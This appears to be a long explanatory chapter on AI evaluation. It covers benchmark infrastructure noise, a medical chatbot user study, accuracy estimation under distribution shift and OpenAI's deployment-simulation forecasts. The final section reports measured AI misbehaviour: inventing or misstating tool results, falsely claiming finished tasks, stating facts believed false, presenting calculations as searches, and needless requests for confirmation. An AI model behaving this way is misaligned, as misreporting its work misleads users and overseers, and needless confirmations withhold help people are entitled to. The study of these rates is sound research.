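The machine an agent works on is a much less visible part of the set-up. In early 2026 Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test machines, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

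Each task runs in a *container*, a closed-off environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. One setting guarantees the container a minimum amount, and another sets the limit at which the computer shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so the computer immediately shut down any container that briefly needed slightly more memory, even if the agent was about to solve the task. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed containers to exceed this amount briefly.

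Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February, reports what happened when the company varied these limits. It ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit at all:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | From 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
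| From 3x to no limit | From 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From 1x to no limit | From 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented spurious crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, a change that chance could easily produce. Most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

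Beyond that point, success rose faster than errors fell. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, the fall in errors would account for only 1.6 of the extra points. The other 2 or so must have come from attempts that had failed at 3x without an infrastructure error. With more memory, agents could use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

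One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works when the memory limit is generous, but when it is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's built-in library, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task favours models that use little memory or models that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but two models could rank in a different order depending on the limit.

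The threefold figure is a rule of thumb for this benchmark. Up to 3x, any effect of the extra resources on success was too small to distinguish from noise, but that doesn't prove there was no effect. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction on its other models, though its size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Scores rose with each increase, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory.

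Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Differences in set-up add uncertainty beyond the sampling error that a score's standard error measures. Repeating a test on the same machines won't reveal this uncertainty, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic's staff have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they haven't measured this.

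### The recalibration of Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's remedy is to set the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to prevent spurious crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, for reasons such as solutions being public or every current model solving the task every time.

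All tasks now have an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

Generous time and computing limits make the score a better measure of what a model can eventually do, but a worse forecast for users who have less time or smaller machines. For example, a programmer who needs a fix in ten minutes learns little from a test that allows eight hours.

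Terminal-Bench's new version numbers show which old results are still usable. If the first number changes, testers have to run the agents again, because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If only the second changes, they can mark the stored answers again, because only the marking rules have changed. If only the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

### People using medical chatbots

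The person using a system can change the result far more than its memory limit does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant.

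The participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had the help of a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

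| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

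Participants with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group. They were worse at identifying conditions, and the control group's odds of doing so correctly were 1.76 times as high. A forecast based only on the models' accuracy would therefore have predicted a benefit that did not occur.

Communication between people and the model failed in both directions. Many people didn't tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

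People also often failed to pick out the right suggestions. At least one relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations or more, but participants named one at most about half as often. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. The participants' lists were therefore only slightly more accurate than random picks from the suggestions would have been.

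The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other's chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. When tested alone, the models received a complete written case, including details that a patient might not think to mention. In the conversations, the models had only what people typed, so adding participants in effect changed the tasks as well as how the answers were used. But members of the public who consult a chatbot don't have a doctor's written summary either, so the result with participants is more relevant to a forecast.

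Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests that might have predicted the problem, and neither predicted it well. They first picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and found that a model could score above 80% on the questions for a scenario where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard, because their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to people's success, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related.

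The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. Newer models might ask better questions, which would help when users leave out details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. The participants also weren't ill, and a frightened patient may behave differently. Only another study with people could measure the current gap.

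### One standard set-up or several

Testers can respond by running every model in one fixed set-up, with the same tools and instructions. Outsiders can then repeat the test. The maintainers of SWE-bench did this in February 2026, when they ran current models with their own small agent and prompts, as Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

However, the same set-up may not suit every model equally well. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models did better in OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command-line scaffold. The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold would work for all models, but after the result with Opus 4.5 it began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models. A forecast based on a standard set-up also applies only to users who work in a similar one.

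The alternative is to report results for several set-ups. A leaderboard from Snorkel AI on the quality of AI-written code lists each model's scaffold, scaffold version and level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has a strict success rate of 16.3% at very high effort, at a cost of $3.87 per stage of a task, and 14.8% at medium effort, at $1.33 per stage. A buyer can use these figures to decide whether the extra 1.5 points are worth almost three times the price. The versions of Codex also differ, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

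Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that testers reword instructions, change data formats and introduce faults such as timeouts, then report how much performance changes. In the Princeton researchers' tests of 14 models, agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, a weakness that a test with a single fixed prompt can't detect.

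Testing several set-ups takes more runs and no longer gives a single, simple ranking. Running five models five times each takes 25 runs of a benchmark in one set-up, but 300 across every combination of four scaffolds and three levels of effort. Readers may also look only at the best result. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Epoch AI charts every combination of model and agent but lists only the best one for each model on its leaderboard. Listing the best score is a fair way to show what a model can achieve, but that score is partly luck and overstates what someone with an ordinary set-up should expect.

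With separate results, a company can calculate a forecast for its own mix of set-ups. If s(c) is the share of requests that the system handles in set-up c, and π_c is the system in that set-up, the forecast is

Σ s(c) · Φ(π_c, M, p)

provided that each set-up receives the same mix of requests. Suppose 70% of the support company's customers use a web chat where the assistant resolves 80% of requests, and 30% use a phone app with a tighter time limit where it resolves 60%. The forecast is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 74%. Published results will rarely cover the company's exact software and limits, so it would do better to use them to choose two or three candidates and then test those in its own set-up. It should let real customers type the requests, because case notes that staff have tidied up already contain the details that customers forget to mention.

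## Can performance on new tasks be estimated without scoring the answers?

The surest way to find out how well the support assistant handles this month's requests is to have staff mark its answers, but marking costs money, and sometimes the right answer arrives too late to be useful. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a bad loan only months after lending the money. A company in this position has marked results from the old distribution p, unmarked tasks from the new distribution q, and the system's answers to both, and wants to estimate the system's accuracy on q.

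Unscored tasks show which kinds of request have become more common, which is all that importance weighting requires. They may also show that the system has become less confident. But they don't include the correct answers, so any estimate of performance depends on an assumption about those answers.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved what must be assumed to determine accuracy on new inputs without their correct answers. Suppose someone knows everything about the old distribution, including the correct answers, and everything about the new inputs except the correct answers. They can calculate any given classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if their assumptions allow only one possibility for how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input.

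If the probabilities are known, calculating the accuracy is easy. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of probabilities both fit the evidence. Take a yes/no problem, and a classifier that, wherever the two sets disagree, gives the answer that is less likely to be correct under the first set than under the second. Its error rate is then higher under the first set. Since the evidence is identical in both cases, no calculation based on it can give the right error rate in both. (For one particular classifier, a weaker assumption may be enough.)

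Covariate shift and label shift are both strong enough assumptions, but they can give different results. Suppose the support company has a simple program that classifies a product as faulty whenever the customer mentions a noise. These are its 100 marked messages from last month:

| | Mentions a noise | No noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

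Out of 100 products, the program was right about 30 faulty ones and 40 sound ones, so its accuracy was 70%. This month, 70 out of 100 messages mention a noise, and nobody has checked the products.

Under covariate shift, a message that mentions a noise still has a 60% chance of being about a faulty product, and a message that doesn't still has an 80% chance of being about a working one. The new accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 66%.

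Under label shift, three quarters of customers with faulty products still mention a noise, as do one third of those with sound products. Only a mix of 88 faulty and 12 sound products would produce 70 such messages (66 + 4). The program is then right about 66 faulty products and 8 sound ones, an accuracy of 74%. The same messages are therefore consistent with accuracy either falling or rising by four points.

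The example that Garg and colleagues use has the same structure, but the input x is a number. It follows one bell curve for class 0 and another for class 1. Class 0 has a share α of the old data, and the new inputs look like a mixture of the same two curves with shares β and 1 − β. The two possible error rates are

Covariate shift: average over the old data of [q(x) / p(x)] × error

Label shift: average over the old data of w(y) × error

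where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and w(y) is β/α for class 0 and (1 − β)/(1 − α) for class 1. Garg and colleagues write that the two rates differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because of a sign error in their proof. If the old classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves, the rates are equal. The impossibility result survives, since it only needs them to differ in some cases.

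Leest and colleagues saw the same problem in their tests with a music service. Importance weighting worked well when customers' behaviour changed and badly when a fault corrupted the records. They also tried *optimal transport*, which assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. It worked well for the fault, with an average error in the F1 score of 0.05, and badly for the change in behaviour, with an average error of 0.41. When both happened at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by 0.06.

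### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new tasks, but neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. ATC instead works as follows:

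1. Run the classifier on marked tasks from the old distribution and record its confidence on each.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these tasks above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them.
3. Run the classifier on unmarked tasks from the new distribution. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets eight out of ten old tasks right. Its confidence is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.52 on those eight, and 0.91 and 0.60 on the two it gets wrong. A threshold of 0.70 matches the 80% accuracy, because eight of the ten confidence values are above it. On ten new tasks, the classifier's confidence is 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.48. Six of these values are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy on the new tasks is 60%.

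One wrong answer (0.91) is above the threshold and one right answer (0.52) is below it, so these two errors cancel out. ATC assumes that the errors also cancel on the new tasks, and its estimate is correct only if they do.

Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model, where a classifier relies partly on a sound feature and partly on a misleading cue, and only the cue's reliability changes. The chest tubes in the lung images are roughly this kind of cue. If the sound feature's range also shrinks, so that more cases are close to the borderline, ATC overestimates accuracy.

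In 2022 ATC was a clear improvement on earlier methods. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for some of the image classifiers in the study:

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New photos for ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| New photos for CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
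| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

New subgroups are a harder test, such as dog breeds that were missing from the examples a classifier learned the category "dog" from. ATC still did better than the other methods on new subgroups, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. The error was also largest where the new data differed most from the old, which is when a company most needs an estimate.

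### What newer methods improve

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a method that adds a general image model trained on very broad data. FRAP puts that model's probabilities on the same scale as the classifier's and combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. The combined probabilities stand in for the missing correct answer. FRAP then scores how well the classifier agrees with them on each task and applies a threshold, as ATC does.

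Across 18 sets of new data, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best earlier method. It was the most accurate method on only six of the 18. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0. Replacing the second model's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's average error only to 8.1 points. Much of its accuracy therefore probably comes from the threshold rather than the second model.

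The same study shows how much ATC depends on the classifier. On new photos for CIFAR-10, ATC's estimates were off by 12 to 13 points, compared with about 3 in the original study. The newer tests included classifiers saved at various stages of training, which may explain the difference.

Another weakness of confidence-based methods is that they treat all classes alike. Classifiers trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about it and underconfident about rare ones, so a single adjustment can correct the overall estimate but leave the estimates for individual classes wrong. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class and combine several confidence measures. They report that their tool, MOVAL, reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. It can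 also estimate what share of rare-disease cases a classifier finds, which matters more to a hospital than overall accuracy. MOVAL is mainly meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner, and its estimates still depend on confidence and accuracy being related in the same way on the new images.

### Language models that write free text

A classifier assigns a probability to every answer on a fixed list, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a low probability for one wording may only mean that there were other good ones. Testers can instead use the probability of a short final answer, ask the model how confident it is, or check how often repeated attempts agree. Any of these can replace confidence in ATC, but the quality of the estimate depends on how closely that measure tracks accuracy on the new tasks.

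Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this link on 316 tasks from 31 datasets. In each task, a language model read rows from a table and estimated the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes. These answers were simpler than free text. Ren and colleagues measured success by AUC, which reflects how well the model ranks the cases.

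Models' advance ratings of how well they would do on a task were a poor guide to their performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, but those of the three weaker models showed almost no relation. The best simple signal was the spread of a model's predictions, since a model that gives every patient nearly the same probability isn't telling them apart. Across the 31 main tasks, the spread explained about 60% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for a small Llama model.

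Confidence was also a worse guide to individual answers on tasks where the model did poorly overall, which limits its use for forecasting. Testers could not rely on success with similar tasks either. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and 81% was between tasks that used the same data. All four models are now old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Ren and colleagues recommend using these signals to choose which tasks to try first, but not to replace marked answers.

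Better calibration helps somewhat. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated reasoning models' confidence on mathematics problems in one group of languages, then tested the models on problems in another group. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 percentage points with the models' own token probabilities and 8 with the new method. The method's statistical guarantee holds only when the calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

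In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested ways to estimate the accuracy of language models that turn questions into database queries. ATC's estimates were off by an average of 17.7 points and were usually too high. The researchers' own method, MetaEvaluator, was off by an average of 3.7 points. On five models that provided only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, its average error was 4.7 points.

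MetaEvaluator needs no marked answers from the new distribution, but it has to be trained on thousands of marked sets of tasks from elsewhere. It learns from these how accuracy changes as the data shift, then adjusts to each new model using that model's results on some of the sets. The learning helps, since simply averaging a model's accuracy on the most similar marked sets was off by about 10 points. The method relies on the new shift affecting accuracy in much the same way as the shifts in the marked sets. Pham and colleagues generated most of those sets artificially, so a company with unusual data can't be sure that this holds.

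Some changes make a model less accurate without making it less confident. If the support company shortens its refund period, for example, an assistant that learned the old policy will be just as confident as before. Accuracy estimates can also be wrong for questions that look familiar. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated accuracy on altered mathematics problems after adjusting for their observable differences from the originals. The estimates were too high, and the error was larger when the alteration changed a problem's logic rather than only its numbers.

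### Marking a small random sample

Collecting more unmarked tasks doesn't solve this problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for classifiers that return a list of plausible answers and should include the right one, say, 90% of the time for every class. Without an assumption about the shift, even unlimited unmarked inputs aren't enough to determine how long the lists need to be, but a marked sample from the new distribution is. With ten classes and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 marked examples of each class before it can safely leave anything off the lists.

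Overall accuracy takes less work to estimate. If staff mark 200 of the assistant's answers, chosen at random from this month's requests, the estimated success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The company can narrow the margin by adding automatic scores, such as those from an *AI judge*, a language model that marks answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this without assuming that the automatic scores are right.

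Let f be the automatic score of an answer and y the mark from staff. With n marked answers and N unmarked ones, the estimate is

Estimate = (mean of f over the N unmarked answers) − (mean of f − y over the n marked answers)

The first term is the accuracy according to the AI judge. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*, measures how much too generous the judge is on average. The 95% margin of error is

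1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Survey statisticians have long called this formula for a mean the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regressions and other quantities, using automatic scores from any machine-learning model.

Suppose the support company has 10,200 new requests. Staff mark 200 of them, and the AI judge marks all of them. On the 200, the results are:

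| | Staff: resolved | Staff: not resolved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge: resolved | 134 | 22 | 156 |
| AI judge: not resolved | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| All | 140 | 60 | 200 |

On the 200 requests, the success rate is 78% by the judge's scores and 70% by the staff's marks, so the rectifier is 8 points. On the other 10,000 requests, the judge's scores give 76%, so the estimate is 76 − 8 = 68%. This is lower than the staff's 70% because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 requests were slightly easier than the rest. The margin is ±5.1 points, compared with ±6.4 for the staff's marks alone. The judge's scores alone would give 76% with a margin of only ±0.8 points, but that estimate is probably wrong.

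A later version of the method multiplies the automatic scores by a weight λ:

Estimate = λ × (mean of f over the unmarked answers) + (mean of y − λf over the marked answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. The best value depends on how closely f and y are related, and the company can estimate it from the marked sample. Here it is about 0.71, which gives an estimate of 68.6% with a margin of ±4.8 points. Without the judge, staff would have to mark about 344 answers to get the same margin, so using the judge reduces their marking by about 42%.

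Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when there are many more unmarked answers than marked ones, the share of marking saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic scores and the human ones. The correlation in the example is 0.65, and its square is 0.43. A correlation of 0.9 would save about 81%, but one of 0.3 would save only 9%. A judge whose scores correlate weakly with human ones therefore helps little, though it does no harm with the right λ and a large enough sample.

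Gao and colleagues tested the method on comparisons between machine-translation systems. With one language model as the judge, 95% confidence intervals based only on its scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined its scores with human scores contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Gao and colleagues warn that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when the marked sample is small, partly because the weight and the variances are uncertain.

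The method also depends on how the company chooses which answers to mark. If staff mark only the requests that customers complain about, the rectifier will be wrong for the rest. Most versions require a random sample or another plan fixed in advance. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), newer versions let testers choose what to mark as results come in. The company must also settle the judge's instructions before looking at the 200 marks, because tuning the instructions on those answers would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

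### How often to repeat the check

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why a company that stops marking and keeps using an old rectifier can get wrong estimates when later batches differ in their true accuracy. In the example, the judge passes 134 of the 140 resolved requests (96%) and 22 of the 60 unresolved ones (37%). If the assistant's true success rate falls to 50% next month, the judge's figure will be about 66%. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 58%, which is still 8 points too high, because there are now more unresolved requests that the judge can wrongly pass.

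A different correction works in this case:

Success rate = (judge's figure − 0.37) / (0.96 − 0.37)

With unrounded figures, this gives the correct 50%. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates on resolved and unresolved requests stay the same, which is a form of label shift. If the new requests are also harder to judge, the correction fails too, and only new marks from staff will show that it has failed.

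The number of answers staff need to mark in each check depends on how large a drop the company wants to detect. Suppose the success rate was 80%. If staff mark 20 random answers and raise an alarm when 12 or fewer are resolved, they have an 87% chance of detecting a drop to 50%, and only a 3% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 75%, they need to mark about 420 answers. Using a judge as good as the one above would reduce that to about 240.

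If the company can mark 400 answers a month, it is usually better to mark 100 a week than all 400 at the end of the month. The company will find a serious problem sooner, and the weekly samples together give about the same precision for the month. More frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each week, the company should expect two or three a year, so it makes sense to mark a second sample before changing anything.

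The company should also run an extra check after any event likely to affect the results, such as a model upgrade, a new refund policy or the arrival of a large customer. Changes in the incoming requests or in the assistant's confidence can also be a reason for one. But Leest and colleagues note that these signals are only weakly related to actual losses in performance, so the regular checks should continue even when the signals are steady.

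Checking more often doesn't help when the right answers take a long time to arrive. A lender that reviews its results every week still learns only about loans it made months ago. To estimate performance on recent loans, it has to use one of the methods that work without scored answers, and it can test that method's assumption only after the borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

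## How well have forecasts of behaviour after release turned out?

Once people start using a new system, its developer can compare the forecast with what happened. OpenAI did this on a large scale for several versions of ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old conversations with each new model to forecast how often it would misbehave. The forecast assumes that people will keep having similar conversations and that the model will run under the same conditions as in the test, and the study directly tests both assumptions. It also tests, on a general-purpose chatbot, whether past use can stand in for a distribution that nobody can define.

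### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Delete the current model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
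4. Have a grader, an AI judge with fixed instructions, mark each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, apply the same grader to a sample of real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Here, a task is a conversation up to the user's latest message, and R is 1 if the reply contains the misbehaviour and 0 if not. Φ is then the rate of misbehaviour, so lower is better.

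The new model writes only one reply in each conversation. Any earlier replies come from the old model, and the simulation can't show how users would react to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Conversations, categories and grading

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the researchers made forecasts only for the other three. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance.

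The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all use through Codex or other companies' software. The results therefore apply to ordinary chats, and a company that builds its own product on the same model can't assume its rates will be similar.

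OpenAI also graded the replies, using GPT-5 Thinking. Because the same grader marked both the simulated and the real replies, the study tests how well OpenAI can forecast the grader's labels. If the grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the predicted one. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the conversations are private.

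### Results for three releases

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, including all four from GPT-5.4, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

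Some of these successes involve very few replies. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, probably a difference of only one or two replies. The real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The forecast rates were also roughly the right size. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

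The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. With the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5.

These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

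| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

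The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it wrongly predicted that invented facts would become half as common. Its worst error was a 21-fold underestimate of the rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.

For the registered comparison with "no change", Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate f by its average loss,

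Loss = −[K · log f + (N − K) · log(1 − f)] / N

where K is the number of replies with the misbehaviour among N real replies. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, so there was no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

Common kinds of misbehaviour influence this average most. The simulation's success with false claims about tools and its failure with invented facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. One bad forecast therefore affected the result a lot, and a developer who relied on it would have been badly misled.

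Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. It was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do worse where rates changed more. Also, nobody knows before release which categories will change.

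The forecasts in the final analysis were revised after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, just before the release, then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the real rates. They corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The simulation did not beat "no change" at any stage (p = 0.64 for the March forecasts and 0.20 for the April ones before correction). It beat the difficult prompts in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because of the late corrections.

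### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment?

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real service does. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate in the extra simulation. Then

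Actual rate / forecast = [actual rate / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

In the first bracket, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the test environment or chance. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from the conversations.

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the extra simulation gives 12 and the actual rate is 30. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 3, with a factor of 1.2 due to the change in conversations and a factor of 2.5 due to the environment. The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast is again 10, the extra simulation gives 20 and the actual rate is 10, the forecast matches the actual rate even though each part is off by a factor of two.

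For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service. They have since corrected this.

The conditions in which the model ran caused more trouble here than the mix of tasks, but that may not hold for other releases. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months, and the comparison used conversations from the second and third weeks after release. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would hold up after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. Rates for the same model often varied more from week to week than between one release and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions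 may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations rather than those from a long period.

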